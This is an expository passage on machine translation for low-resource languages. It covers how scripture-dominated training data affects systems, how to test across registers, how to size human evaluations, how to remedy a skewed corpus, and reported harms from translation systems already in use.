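*PaliBench* (2026) uses a similar comparison for Pali, a classical language of Buddhist scripture. It checks whether a machine translation is as close to at least one human translation as the human translations are to each other. Suppose the Dhao system scores 36 chrF++ on verses and 24 on leaflets, while a second translator's versions score about 50 on both when compared with the first translator's. The leaflets are no harder to match than the verses, so the 12-point drop probably comes from the system. If the second translator's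 score also falls to 38 on leaflets, the text may explain the whole drop. *PaliBench* notes that this method measures similarity, not correctness. A system that repeats a translator's doubtful choice gets full credit for it.

Finally, Dhao speakers judge a sample of translations from each register, including some by humans, without being told which are which. For a medicine leaflet, a reader who has not seen the original can say how many tablets to give and how often, and a bilingual colleague can check the answer against the original. This catches fluent translations that give the wrong dose, which readers would miss if they were asked only whether the text sounds natural.

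### The tests that already exist

Collecting new test text takes time, so a developer should first check whether a public test covers the language. The table lists the main ones. Languages written in two scripts count twice in the first three rows.

| Test | Languages | Kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel of John | 1,561 | scripture |
| BOUQuET | 275 | fiction, dialogue, social media posts, comments, how-to, websites, opinion, other |
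| FLORES+ | 213 | Wikipedia, news, travel guides |
| NTREX-128 | 128 | news |
| SMOL | 115 | selected web sentences, documents written by a language model |
| NLLB-MD | 6 | chat, news, health |

FLORES+ covers three sources, but Andrews and colleagues consider their registers similar. All three are mostly edited prose written for strangers, so a good score on FLORES+ is better evidence that a system will work for a news site than for a clinic giving instructions to a mother.

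BOUQuET comes closer. Linguists wrote its sentences in languages other than English, arranged them in paragraphs and labelled them by register. The labels record how the speaker and listener interact, how much preparation the text involved, and whether the two are social equals. The how-to category is the nearest to a leaflet. However, the test portion had only 889 sentences in 2025, or about 110 per category if the eight were the same size.

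Andrews and colleagues also used a neural network's representation of sentences to measure how far each test is from public samples of the eight categories. BOUQuET was the closest in every category, but by a small margin. For how-to text, its distance was 0.28, compared with 0.31 for the version of FLORES then in use. Three translation systems also scored higher on BOUQuET than on NLLB-MD, which suggests that BOUQuET's sentences are easier. Easier sentences help volunteers translate the test into more languages, but a system may do worse on a leaflet full of drug names than its BOUQuET score implies.

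In *SMOL*, Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) released the SMOL dataset as training data, so a developer can use it as a test only by holding some of it out. The dataset's first part is 863 English sentences, chosen to cover about 5,500 common words and professionally translated into 81 languages. They are a good check on vocabulary, but denser than ordinary text. The second part has up to 584 documents in 100 languages. The team checked the translations for duplicates, copied machine translation and the wrong language, but not for fluency, because it had no independent speakers for many of the languages. A developer also has to make sure the model has not already trained on SMOL. The Omnilingual MT models have, so developers can't use SMOL to test them.

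Most languages have no secular test. BOUQuET and FLORES+ together cover at most 488 language-script pairs, so about 6,900 of the world's roughly 7,400 languages are in neither, and the smaller tests add few. Adding the Gospel of John brings the total to 1,666 languages. Developers could extend the Gospel test to the many other languages that have a complete New Testament, but extending BOUQuET or FLORES+ would require new translations.

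### Omnilingual MT and its 1,600 languages

Omnilingual MT, a family of translation models from Meta, supports over 1,600 languages, but this coverage depends heavily on the Bible. The Bible is available in about 1,600 languages, more than any other human-translated source in the training data. Alastruey and colleagues built one branch, OMT-LLaMA, directly on the Llama 3 language model, and another, OMT-NLLB, with separate parts for reading and writing. They warn that a model trained to write biblical text will produce a "very unnatural style" and errors, though training a model only to understand it may do less harm.

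The team's three tests together cover 1,714 language-script pairs. For at least 1,226 of these (72%), the only test text is the Gospel of John. Among pairs with 1,000 to 40,000 parallel texts, roughly the size of a Bible or less, the share is at least 94%.

The team tested how well the models understood 1,560 languages by having them translate the Gospel of John from each one into English. People could not rate all these translations, so the team predicted their ratings from MetricX, a learned score like COMET. People had already rated translations of BOUQuET text on a scale up to 5. The team used those ratings to fit a curve that converts MetricX scores into human ratings, then applied it to the Gospel translations. An average of 2.5 means roughly that the model conveys the core meaning of most sentences.

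OMT-LLaMA scored at least 2.5 in 440 languages, OMT-NLLB in 416, and Meta's older NLLB model in 221. At a stricter threshold of 3.5, all three models passed in only about 130 languages. The new models therefore roughly doubled the number of languages with passable results but hardly changed the number with good ones.

Even 440 is probably too high for other registers, because the new models had trained on the rest of the Bible and may have memorized the English Gospel. The figure could also be off in either direction because the team fitted the curve to ratings of everyday text and then used it on scripture.

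Generation was harder. When the older models translated John from English, their scores fell to nearly the level of random output after the best 300 to 400 languages, while the new models stayed above that level for about 1,200. Models often wrote in the wrong language, so the team used language-identification software to correct most of the scores. None of the scores measure grammar or naturalness in most of these languages, and Alastruey and colleagues say they cannot tell how many languages have good enough output. "Support" for 1,200 languages therefore means that the output resembles the right Gospel verse in the right language better than chance would.

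BOUQuET tests performance on other kinds of text. The table shows average chrF++ scores, with languages grouped by how many parallel texts the team had for each.

| Parallel texts | Languages | Into English: OMT-LLaMA | Into English: NLLB | From English: OMT-LLaMA | From English: NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 million | 23 | 65.1 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 62.9 |
| 1–50 million | 72 | 53.5 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
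| 40,000–1 million | 79 | 38.7 | 32.1 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| 1,000–40,000 | 48 | 27.6 | 25.5 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Under 1,000 | 53 | 21.6 | 22.7 | 12.6 | 13.2 |

For the 48 languages with about a Bible's worth of text or less, OMT-LLaMA leads NLLB by only 1.3 points when translating into them. Its average of 18.8 is about what Gemini scored on Dhao without evident knowledge of the language. On the Gospel of John, the new models led in hundreds of languages. The contrast is only suggestive because the two tests cover different languages, but it is what one would expect if much of the lead on John came from training on the other books of the Bible.

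Human ratings are more favourable to the new models. Raters scored OMT-LLaMA higher than the strongest older system in 44 of 57 translation directions. In the 18 directions from a language with more text into one with less, OMT-LLaMA averaged 2.99 and the older system 1.61. So the models have improved outside scripture in at least some smaller languages. But the 57 directions involve only 80 language varieties, about a twentieth of those the models support, and in three directions both systems got mostly the lowest possible ratings.

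### Kokborok on general and biblical text

A team working on one language can report results for each register separately with little extra work. Kokborok, spoken by about 1.5 million people, mostly in the Indian state of Tripura, was missing from NLLB. Nyalang and Debbarma (2026), in *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok*, fine-tuned a small version of NLLB on 36,052 sentence pairs. Of these, 9,284 came from SMOL and 1,769 from the Bible. The other 24,999 were everyday English sentences that Google's Gemini had translated. They tested the system on 500 held-out sentences from the SMOL documents and 499 Bible verses.

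| Direction | Test text | BLEU before fine-tuning | BLEU after | chrF after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into Kokborok | general | 0.50 | 15.25 | 47.67 |
| Into Kokborok | Bible | 0.09 | 17.30 | 47.11 |
| Into English | general | 0.63 | 38.56 | 53.92 |
| Into English | Bible | 0.32 | 28.03 | 48.18 |

The system did clearly better on general text than on the Bible when translating into English. It translated the two about equally well into Kokborok, even though scripture makes up only 5% of the training pairs. BLEU was slightly higher for the Bible, and chrF was slightly higher for general text.

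The paper's summary gives scores of 17.30 for translation into Kokborok, from the Bible test, and 38.56 for translation into English, from the general test. An organisation that wants to translate general text into Kokborok needs the general-test score of 15.25, which appears only in the full results. The paper also compares the 38.56 with the previous best score of 2.99, although the earlier system was tested on the Bible. The closest comparison is 28.03 with 2.99, though the earlier system had trained only on Bible text.

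Both tests are in-domain because the training data contains SMOL documents and Bible verses. Nyalang and Debbarma drew the general test sentences at random from the SMOL documents and removed only exact English matches from the training data, so it probably still contained other sentences from the same documents. Holding out whole documents would have made the test harder. They would also have had to train a version on only the Bible pairs to measure how much a model can learn from scripture alone.

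Three people rated the Kokborok translations of 50 more everyday sentences, giving averages of 3.74 out of 5 for meaning and 3.70 for fluency. The two raters with linguistic training agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.67 for meaning (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The untrained native speaker hardly agreed with either of them (0.13 and 0.00), despite a similar average score. Raters with similar averages can therefore disagree about which sentences are good. Asking readers to state the dose would give the clinic a clearer answer than asking them for a score out of five.

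### Failures that an average score hides

Before fine-tuning, the Kokborok system's output was useless, with BLEU scores below 1, but its COMET scores were still between 0.25 and 0.29, on a scale where good translations score close to 1. After fine-tuning, raters found the output mostly adequate, and its COMET scores were between 0.66 and 0.71. Bad output received even higher COMET scores in the English–Sinhala–Tamil experiments by Ranathunga and colleagues. Some of their Gemma 3 1B models produced degenerate output that scored 1.5 chrF++ or less, but its COMET scores averaged 0.40 and reached 0.54.

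No fixed COMET score therefore separates usable from useless output across languages. COMET can still rank systems correctly. *PaliBench* found that COMET's rankings agreed well with those of other measures, even though COMET was trained on modern languages and not on Pali. The paper advises caution only about the absolute scores.

A developer can find the floor for Dhao by scoring output that is known to be wrong, such as the human translation of a different sentence, the unchanged English text, or one Dhao word repeated over and over. All three are worth trying because different failures can get different scores. If the wrong translations average 0.45, a score of 0.50 is very little evidence that a system can translate into Dhao.

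Averages also conceal rare failures. Suppose 90% of a system's translations score 0.80 and the other 10% are degenerate and score 0.40. The average is

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.76,

only 0.04 below that of a system that never fails. The developer should count the failures separately. Software can find empty output, endless repetition and many sentences in the wrong language, but only a reader can find a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

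### How many sentences to judge

The number of sentences that readers must judge depends on how precise the answer has to be. If they find hallucinations in a share p of n randomly chosen sentences, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

A rate of 34%, close to what Wang and Sennrich found for their medical models, has a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points when measured on 500 sentences, so the true rate probably lies between 30% and 38%. Halving the margin takes four times as many sentences.

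This formula fails when readers find no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. Instead, the developer can ask how high the true rate could be and still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For 150 sentences,

(1 − p)¹⁵⁰ = 0.05,

so p is 2.0%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of sentences.

| Sentences judged | Margin if 34% fail | Highest plausible rate if none fail |
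|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.1 points | 5.8% |
| 150 | 7.6 points | 2.0% |
| 500 | 4.2 points | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 1.7 points | 0.1% |

A system that fails on only 2% of sentences can still fail somewhere in most leaflets. If a leaflet has 40 sentences and they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%.

In practice, failures cluster. A system that mistranslates "tablets" will probably do so throughout a leaflet, so 50 sentences from one leaflet tell the developer less than 50 from different leaflets. If readers judge m sentences from each leaflet, and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same leaflet, n sentences are worth only about

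n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 150 sentences from three leaflets are worth about 43, and no failures would still allow a rate of about 7%. Five sentences from each of 30 leaflets are worth 125, which lowers the limit to 2.4%.

A random sample will also contain few of the sentences where an error is most dangerous. Readers should check a separate set of these, made up of doses, age limits, and warnings that contain "not". The results should list this set's failure rate separately, because adding these sentences to the random sample would distort the estimate for ordinary text.

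## Repairing a skewed corpus or model

If a system trained on scripture fails a test on leaflets, the developer has to add other data. The choice depends on what data already exists in the language and what its speakers have time to produce. Choosing which religious text to train on achieves little. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* compares ways of selecting religious text for Guinea-Bissau Creole, and none gave a better average score on everyday sentences than using all of the Bible and *Watchtower* text.

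The selection experiment shows how much sentence length matters. Models trained on the shorter half of the religious text scored 3.3 BLEU on everyday sentences, while models trained on the longer half scored 1.2, even though the longer half contains more words. Training on all the text gave 4.2. The everyday sentences are short, so the shorter half's advantage over the longer half fits the idea that a model learns its sentence length from its training text.

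### A few hundred translated sentences

The Creole team trained Transformers from scratch to translate Creole to and from English and Portuguese. The religious text came to about 36,000 sentence pairs. For testing, the team set aside 1,000 example sentences from a Portuguese–Creole dictionary, such as "My grandfather suffered a heart attack." The models averaged 20.6 BLEU on unseen Bible verses and 4.2 on these everyday sentences.

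The team then added small amounts of other text to the training data. The table shows averages over the four directions, with five training runs for each.

| Added to the religious text | BLEU on everyday sentences |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2 |
| 219 sentences from articles on how the Jehovah's Witnesses use donations | 4.4 |
| 1,983 dictionary words | 4.9 |
| 300 dictionary sentences | 8.2 |
| 600 dictionary sentences | 9.7 |
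| 600 dictionary sentences, each repeated 5 times | 10.9 |
| 600 dictionary sentences, each repeated 10 times | 10.0 |
| Words, donation articles and 600 sentences repeated 5 times | 11.9 |

The first 300 sentences made up less than 1% of the training pairs but nearly doubled the score. The next 300 added another 1.5 points. The models got no worse at translating verses.

Repeating sentences in the training data is called oversampling. If a developer includes each new sentence r times, training reduces

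(loss on the religious pairs) + r · (loss on the new pairs),

so each new sentence counts r times as much as a verse. With 600 sentences, five copies raise their share of the training pairs from about 2% to 8%, and ten copies raise it to 14%.

In the earlier example with 500 stone tablets and 10 pills, a context that favours pills by 10 to 1 was too weak to change the translation. Six copies of each clinic sentence would bring the ratio down to 500 to 60, and the model would then translate the word as pills. But it would still have seen only ten different contexts for that meaning, and with enough copies it may memorise them.

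Five copies clearly helped in two of the four translation directions, raising the score from 10.2 to 12.7 for Creole into Portuguese and from 8.9 to 11.0 for English into Creole. In the other two, results varied so much between identical training runs that the comparison shows little. Ten copies scored lower than five in three of the four directions, but some of those differences could also be due to chance. Five is a reasonable number to try first, though it hasn't been shown to be the best.

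The gain may be somewhat specific to the dictionary. Its example sentences are short and simple because they are meant for learners, and the training and test sentences came from the same book. The models may therefore have learned the book's style as well as everyday vocabulary. This is a reason for the clinic to translate sentences from real leaflets rather than from a general phrase book.

The team might have got more out of the same sentences by selecting models differently. During training, it kept the version of each model that scored best on a validation set made up entirely of Bible verses and *Watchtower* paragraphs, so it may have discarded a version that was better on everyday sentences. A developer who has 300 leaflet sentences should probably set aside 50 of them for choosing between versions.

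### Why a speaker's ratings barely moved

A native speaker of Creole also rated translations for accuracy and fluency from 1 to 5. The ratings were almost the same with and without the 600 dictionary sentences, although BLEU had more than doubled. The team suspects both sets of translations were too poor for the improvement to show.

Suppose, for example, that one model translates the sentence about the heart attack as "My father was tempted in the desert" and another as "My grandfather suffered a great loss". The second translation shares four consecutive words with the reference, so it gets a higher BLEU score. But neither mentions a heart attack, and a reader would rate both poorly.

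The rating experiment was also small. The speaker rated 25 translations per direction from each system, or 100 per system. If ratings vary with a standard deviation of one point, the 95% margin for the difference between two systems is about

1.96 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.28 points,

so the experiment could easily have missed a real but small improvement.

The ratings show that a model trained from scratch on this much text is not usable with or without the 600 sentences, not that the sentences were a waste of money. The team concludes that a working Creole system needs either a pre-trained model or much more varied text. In the African news experiments, a few thousand news sentences made a large difference with a pre-trained model.

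### A dictionary

Many languages have a published dictionary but no translated leaflets. In *Embedding Initialization for Unseen Low-resource Languages in Multilingual NMT*, Ntohsi, Tuyishimire and colleagues (2026) tested what a dictionary adds for Limbum, a language of Cameroon that NLLB does not cover. They fine-tuned NLLB to translate Limbum into English, once on 5,904 New Testament verses and 1,166 dictionary entries, and once on the verses alone.

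| Training text | chrF++ on New Testament verses | chrF++ on dictionary entries |
|---|---|---|
| Verses only | 47.44 | 15.30 |
| Verses and dictionary entries | 47.95 | 25.48 |

The dictionary raised the score on other dictionary entries by 10.2 points but hardly changed the score on scripture. In the Creole study, 1,983 words raised BLEU on everyday sentences by only 0.6 points.

Pre-training probably explains much of the contrast. NLLB already writes good English, so it only has to learn from each Limbum entry how a new word maps to English it knows, whereas the Creole models had to learn everything from their own corpus. Ntohsi and colleagues also trained a Transformer from scratch on the verses and dictionary entries together. It scored only 6.36 on the test entries, less than half of what NLLB scored without training on any entries.

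The tests also differed. The Creole team tested whether a word list helped with whole sentences. The Limbum test consists of 146 dictionary entries averaging about five English words, so the training and test items have the same form. The 10-point gain is good evidence that the model learned to translate dictionary entries, but it is unknown whether it would also translate a leaflet better. Translating 100 leaflet sentences with both versions of the model would settle this.

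The Limbum results also suggest that a dictionary is a better addition to the training data than more scripture. The last quarter of the training corpus, about 1,770 pairs, raised the overall score by 2.4 points on a test that was itself mostly scripture.

### A dictionary and English text of the right kind

The developer can use a dictionary to turn English text, such as the clinic's leaflets, into artificial training data. *From Priest to Doctor* (Marashian, Rice et al., 2024) compared several ways of doing this for medical and government documents. It tested Croatian, Icelandic, Maltese, Polish and Ukrainian, which are not short of text but were missing from the pre-training of mBART, the starting model. For each language, it limited the data to about 7,000 New Testament verses, a dictionary and up to 200,000 English sentences from the new domain.

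The simplest method, DALI, worked best in most of the tests. It has four steps:

1. Collect English sentences from the new domain.
2. List the most common words in them and find one translation for each.
3. Replace every English word with its translation, keeping the English word order.
4. Fine-tune the model on the English sentences paired with these word-for-word versions, together with the Bible verses.

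For "eye medicine", step 3 produces the Maltese "għajn mediċina". Correct Maltese reverses the word order and changes the words' form. Every batch of training data contains as many real verses as artificial pairs, so the model always trains on some correct grammar. With 200,000 artificial pairs, each verse appears about 28 times as often as each artificial pair.

The table compares DALI with a model fine-tuned only on the Bible. The scores are averages over the languages.

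| Test text | chrF, Bible only | chrF, DALI | BLEU, Bible only | BLEU, DALI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 19.0 | 39.7 | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| Medical | 18.3 | 42.5 | 1.3 | 13.5 |

chrF more than doubled, but BLEU remained low, especially for government text. This is what one would expect from output with many correct stems in the wrong form and order.

One of the Maltese test sentences advises patients that if their other eye medicine is an ointment, they should use it last. According to Google Translate's English version of the outputs, the model trained only on the Bible wrote that the other woman should be punished in the end. DALI got most of the sentence right but turned the ointment into an "infusion". A nurse would reject the first output at once but might not notice the wrong kind of medicine in the second.

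A Polish speaker then rated each system's translations of 25 government sentences for meaning on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 0.12 for the Bible-only model and 0.20 for DALI, and both scored close to 0 for grammar. Yet DALI had raised chrF on Polish government text from 19.1 to 36.3. Marashian and colleagues warn against using these methods in critical contexts such as giving medical advice, and the ratings support that warning.

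The results may also overstate how well the method would work for a language like Dhao. The team built dictionaries of 8,000 to 10,000 entries by looking up about 5,000 common words and their inflected forms in Google Translate. For Dhao, someone would have to write the missing entries by hand, since the grammar book supplies only 2,377. The clinic is unlikely to have 200,000 English sentences of its own, though it could add public health leaflets from elsewhere.

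DALI uses a single translation for each word, so someone writing the dictionary entries by hand can choose the meaning that fits a clinic. "Tablets" is then translated as pills in every artificial sentence. Marashian and colleagues expect dictionaries made for the domain to improve the results.

### A grammar book and a large language model

A developer can also leave the translation model as it is and have a large language model correct its output. Setiawan and colleagues did this for Dhao. Their fine-tuned NLLB model had scored 36.17 chrF++ on New Testament verses but 27.11 on the first 500 verses of Genesis.

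Their system first uses NLLB to draft a translation of the verse. It then searches the New Testament and the grammar book for Dhao–English sentence pairs that might help. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the English verse, the draft, the sentence pairs and a word list, with instructions to correct the draft only where necessary. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation because the model works from text retrieved for each input.

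The search that worked best goes word by word. For each word of the English verse, it finds the ten sentence pairs containing the most similar English word, where

similarity = 1 − (letters to change, add or remove) / (length of the longer word),

and it ignores anything below 0.5. A verse gets about 137 examples on average. The search compares only English words, so it needs no software that understands Dhao.

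The table shows how each kind of help changed the result on Genesis.

| System | spBLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB draft | 7.66 | 27.11 |
| Draft corrected by Gemini, no examples | 10.65 | 27.94 |
| With five fixed verses as examples | 12.54 | 29.62 |
| With the whole word list | 16.27 | 31.32 |
| With examples found word by word | 18.93 | 35.28 |
| With both examples and word list | 19.88 | 35.21 |

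Even without examples, Gemini could repair some obvious failures, such as a draft that repeated the same few syllables. The examples and the word list helped with errors of meaning. In the story of the Tower of Babel, the draft had "King David" where the English has "the Lord", and Gemini corrected it.

The number of examples mattered more than how the software chose them. Searches based on whole sentences levelled off at about 60 examples, and the best of them reached 34.98 chrF++. Using 60 examples per sentence is nearly as good as using 137, and it costs less for a developer who pays for each word in the prompt.

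Setiawan and colleagues describe the final score as almost matching the New Testament score. The system recovered 89% of the loss in chrF++ but only 70% in spBLEU. The comparison also favours the system, because the New Testament score of 36.17 is for uncorrected drafts. Gemini's corrections might have raised that score too, leaving some of the gap in place.

Genesis is also easier to translate than a leaflet. Many of the words in Genesis that are missing from the New Testament are probably names from the genealogies, which Gemini can carry over from the English. Searching only the New Testament, without the grammar book, still gave 35.01 chrF++, presumably because Genesis and the New Testament share so many phrases.

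The search would find worse examples for a leaflet about pills. Few New Testament verses contain "tablets", so it would add verses with "tables", which have a similarity of 0.86. Gemini would then have to write about pills using examples about stone tablets and money changers' tables. The developer would have to add translated leaflet sentences to the collection that the software searches, which requires no retraining. The developer would also have to change the instructions, because Setiawan and colleagues told Gemini that it was an expert Bible translator.

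They also added the grammar book's sentences to the fine-tuning data, and chrF++ on Genesis fell slightly, from 27.11 to 26.62. This is consistent with the Creole result, since a small addition could be expected to help only with text that resembles it. The Creole models gained from dictionary sentences when translating other dictionary sentences, whereas Genesis is very different from the examples in a grammar book. Nobody tested the Dhao models on everyday sentences, where the grammar book might well have helped.

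A dictionary is also more useful to a large language model than to a small translation model. When Marashian and colleagues gave mBART dictionary suggestions along with each sentence, its average scores were slightly worse than without them. Gemini's score rose by more than 3 points when it received the Dhao word list.

### Commissioning new translations

With a larger budget, the developer can pay for a varied collection of translated text. One example is MeDLEy, which Alastruey and colleagues built as training data for Omnilingual MT. It has 605 paragraphs, about 2,200 sentences and 34,000 English words, and professionals translated it into 109 languages with little available text.

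The paragraphs cover five domains. Linguists wrote them in five languages and planned them around 61 grammatical features, so that a translation into almost any language will contain a wide range of that language's grammar. The linguists avoided jargon and noted the context, such as who is speaking. Translators can work from eight languages, including Indonesian, Swahili and French.

SMOL, by contrast, focuses on common words, and all its translations start from English. It also comes with a list of 4,000 words and short phrases in 173 languages. SMOL therefore suits a developer whose corpus mainly lacks vocabulary, while MeDLEy is better for grammar and for text in connected paragraphs. The Kokborok system was trained with SMOL, but no version was trained without it, so it isn't clear how much SMOL contributed.

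Neither collection is aimed at health advice. A translator who handles 2,000 words a day would need 17 working days to translate a collection the size of MeDLEy, but little more than two to translate 300 leaflet sentences of 15 words each. For a clinic that only needs leaflets, those sentences are the obvious place to start. A broad collection makes more sense when several organisations share the cost and want to use the system for different purposes.

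### Text produced by machines

Back-translation produces training pairs from text that exists only in the smaller language. An existing system translates the text into English, and the developer trains a new model to turn that English back into the original text. A translation model learns to write from the target side of its training pairs. People wrote that side in back-translation, whereas in DALI it is a word-for-word imitation.

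Alastruey and colleagues added back-translated pairs, discarding those whose two sides seemed too different in meaning, and measured the effect on Wikipedia-style sentences from FLORES+. For the group of languages with the least text, chrF++ scores rose from 20.0 to 24.3 when translating from English and from 38.2 to 41.3 when translating into English.

They recommend that such pairs make up 10–20% of the training text for these languages. The evidence for an upper limit is modest. For translation into English, the score peaked at 41.1 with a share of 20% and fell to 39.9 with 75%. For translation from English, the scores stayed between 20.7 and 21.3 at every share they tried. For languages with more text, the scores kept rising as the share increased to 75%.

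Back-translation needs secular text in the language to broaden a corpus beyond scripture, and Dhao has very little. Clinic staff could collect some by asking speakers to write down everyday stories or explain how to care for a sick child, which is quicker than translating. A poor Dhao-to-English system would translate these texts into poor English, but the new model would still learn to write Dhao from genuine text.

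If there is no such text, a large language model might be able to write it. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) tried this in six languages. For each language, one speaker wrote 40 sentences and five paragraphs, at least about 600 words in total. For every new text, software gives the model three of these as examples, along with 300 words from a dictionary. A tenth of the dictionary words are very common, and the rest relate to a topic such as food or health.

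The word lists helped most in Hitu, a language of Indonesia whose dictionary has only 1,347 words. Two speakers rated the fluency of five-word sentences at 2.28 out of 5 when the model had only the examples, and at 3.39 when it also had the word lists. Paragraphs improved from 2.12 to 2.83. The share of generated words missing from the dictionary fell from 61% to 6%, but this is a weak test because the model was told to choose its words from that dictionary.

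The word lists made the output worse in languages the models already handled well. The fluency of Vietnamese paragraphs fell from 4.52 to 3.54, apparently because the dictionary included valid but unusual words and lacked some everyday ones. The Javanese dictionary mainly covered a different dialect from the one the raters spoke. Developers should therefore have a speaker of the language check the dictionary before they generate thousands of sentences from it.

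The speaker should check the output too. Sinanta and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the texts, and it rated the Hitu texts 1.2 points higher on average than people did. They did not train any model on the generated text, so its value as training data is unknown. A rating of 3.4 suggests many sentences contain mistakes, which a model would learn as correct usage. The method also produces only the Hitu text, so someone still has to supply a translation.

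### Choosing a remedy

For the Dhao clinic, the best first purchase is a translation of about 300 leaflet sentences. The developer can use them for fine-tuning and add them to the examples in a large language model's prompt. The leaflets used for testing have to stay out of both so that the test remains fair. The developer can also include the existing word list in the prompt at no extra cost. When fine-tuning a pre-trained model, the developer should limit the amount of scripture, since too much can make the model lose what it learned about other kinds of text.

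The table lists the remedies by what the developer has available. The scores come from different languages, measures and tests, so they cannot be used to rank the remedies.

| What the developer has | What to do | Measured effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripture and access to a large language model | Have it correct drafts, using similar verses as examples | Dhao: 27.1 to 35.0 chrF++ on Genesis | Tested only on scripture |
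| 300–600 sentences from the intended use | Add them to the training data, and try about five copies of each | Creole: 4.2 to between 8.2 and 10.9 BLEU | Ratings barely changed in models trained from scratch |
| About 1,000 dictionary entries | Fine-tune a pre-trained model on them together with the verses | Limbum: 15.3 to 25.5 chrF++ on dictionary entries | Not tested on whole everyday sentences |
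| A large dictionary and much English text of the right kind | Create word-for-word training pairs (DALI) | Medical text: 18.3 to 42.5 chrF | Ungrammatical, and unsafe for medical advice |
| Secular text in the language, without translations | Back-translate it | Languages with the least text: 20.0 to 24.3 chrF++ from English | Most such languages have little secular text |
| A dictionary and a speaker with a day or two to spare | Generate text from word lists, then have the speaker correct it | Hitu: fluency of short sentences 2.3 to 3.4 out of 5 | Not yet tested as training data |

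## Deciding whether to release a system, and checking it in use

Users type things that no tester thought of. In 2018, Google Translate was found to turn repeated or meaningless words in some smaller languages into religious prophecy. According to Motherboard, Vice's technology site, typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori into English produced a message about the Doomsday Clock and the "end times and Jesus' return". Strings of "ag", translated from Somali, produced references to cubits, Deuteronomy and the "name of the LORD". Kelleher (2018), in *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*, quotes one output in full, which says that "the tribe of the sons of Gershon" had 150,000 members. Kelleher gives the input language as Irish, but Motherboard, the original source, identifies it as Somali.

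Motherboard asked two outside experts for an explanation, but they could only guess. Alexander Rush, then at Harvard, said that a neural system learns to produce something that looks like human language "at all costs", so very unusual input can produce fluent text unrelated to it. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies pointed out that Somali, Hawaiian and Maori have little translated text, and suggested that Google might have trained on the Bible. A Google spokesperson said only that nonsense input had produced nonsense output, and declined to say whether the training text included religious works.

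Macduff Hughes, the head of Google Translate, gave a fuller answer in a January 2019 interview with The Verge, *Google's head of translation on fighting bias in language* (Vincent, 2019). Hughes said that a model given gibberish outputs something common on the target side of its training data, which for many low-resource languages "often happens to be religious". For some languages, the first translated material Google found was the Bible. He said the model would have produced legalese if the training data had been legal documents.

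The model did more than copy verses. It put a new number into a biblical pattern where the Book of Numbers counts 7,500 males among Gershon's descendants. The Doomsday Clock message probably drew on modern religious writing, since the clock dates from 1947.

The case is good evidence that religious training text can appear in a deployed system's output when the input gives the model nothing to translate. It doesn't show how often Google Translate put religious language into real sentences, because the inputs were nonsense and users shared the strangest results. Hughes described what "usually" happens but didn't confirm what Google had used for Maori or Somali. When Motherboard sent Google an example, that output disappeared from the service, but this doesn't show that Google had fixed the cause.

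### Reported harm from systems in use

Most reports of harm from machine translation in languages with little digital text concern asylum. *Lost in AI mistranslation* (2025), by the translators' collective Respond Crisis Translation, tests large language models in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish. It argues that unsupervised machine translation creates "inconsistencies" in applications, which officials then use to reject them. In the most frequently cited case, which the AI Incident Database lists as an allegation (*Incident 532*), a translation tool changed "I" to "we" in a Pashto speaker's written statement, and a US agency denied the claim because the statement no longer matched the spoken account. A Lowy Institute commentary appears to describe the same case, so there are probably fewer incidents than articles.

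An earlier report, published by Context and carried in TRT World's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*, quotes one translator's estimate that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. He worked with the same collective, whose clients may be more likely to have had such problems. The report attributes the problems to the shortage of text and the models' reliance on English as an intermediary. A journalist interviewed by PBS blames idioms, dialects and slang. Formal training text would contain little slang, so register may have contributed, but the journalist doesn't make that connection.

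Mint's *Can AI Translate Languages the Internet Has Barely Learned?* (2026) says that a model trained largely on religious or government text may struggle with everyday speech and healthcare, but it gives no example of someone harmed. There is very little evidence that a skewed register in training data has harmed users of a deployed system. This may be partly because such harm is hard to trace. Users often can't read one side of the translation, and developers seldom publish their training text.

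Failed translations in Alaska show what can happen when nobody checks the output, though the sources don't say that a machine produced them. After Typhoon Merbok in September 2022, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid a California company $27,800 to translate information about disaster aid into Yup'ik and Iñupiaq. KYUK's *Lost in translation* (2023) reports that speakers could not understand the documents. One had a sentence about drawing a line on the ice in place of information about the Small Business Administration. The linguist Gary Holton traced whole phrases to a collection of language and folklore from the Russian Far East, published in the 1940s. Another document, supposedly in Iñupiaq, used the script of Inuktitut, a Canadian language.

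A FEMA spokesperson admitted that the text had looked strange to him from the start, but the agency sent documents to radio stations and newspapers. It later removed them and hired an Alaska-based company. By the time another typhoon hit the region in October 2025, FEMA required a second review of every translation and said it used only Alaska-based vendors for these languages, according to High Country News. It did not say whether it had rules on AI.

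### Bible text and everyday Guarani Mbya

About 8,000 people, most of them in southern and southeastern Brazil, speak Guarani Mbya. In *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*, Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024) measured what Bible text adds to a translation system for the language and how much of that text appears in the output. They fine-tuned a German–English model to translate Guarani Mbya into English, using 6,340 New Testament verses and 3,155 sentence pairs from a dictionary, short stories and teaching texts. The table gives average chrF scores on 300 other sentences from the secular sources and on the Gospel of Matthew, which the team kept out of training.

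| Fine-tuning text | Secular sentences | Gospel of Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 15 |
| Verses only | 20 | 46 |
| Secular text only | 25 | 21 |
| Verses, then secular text | 32 | 35 |
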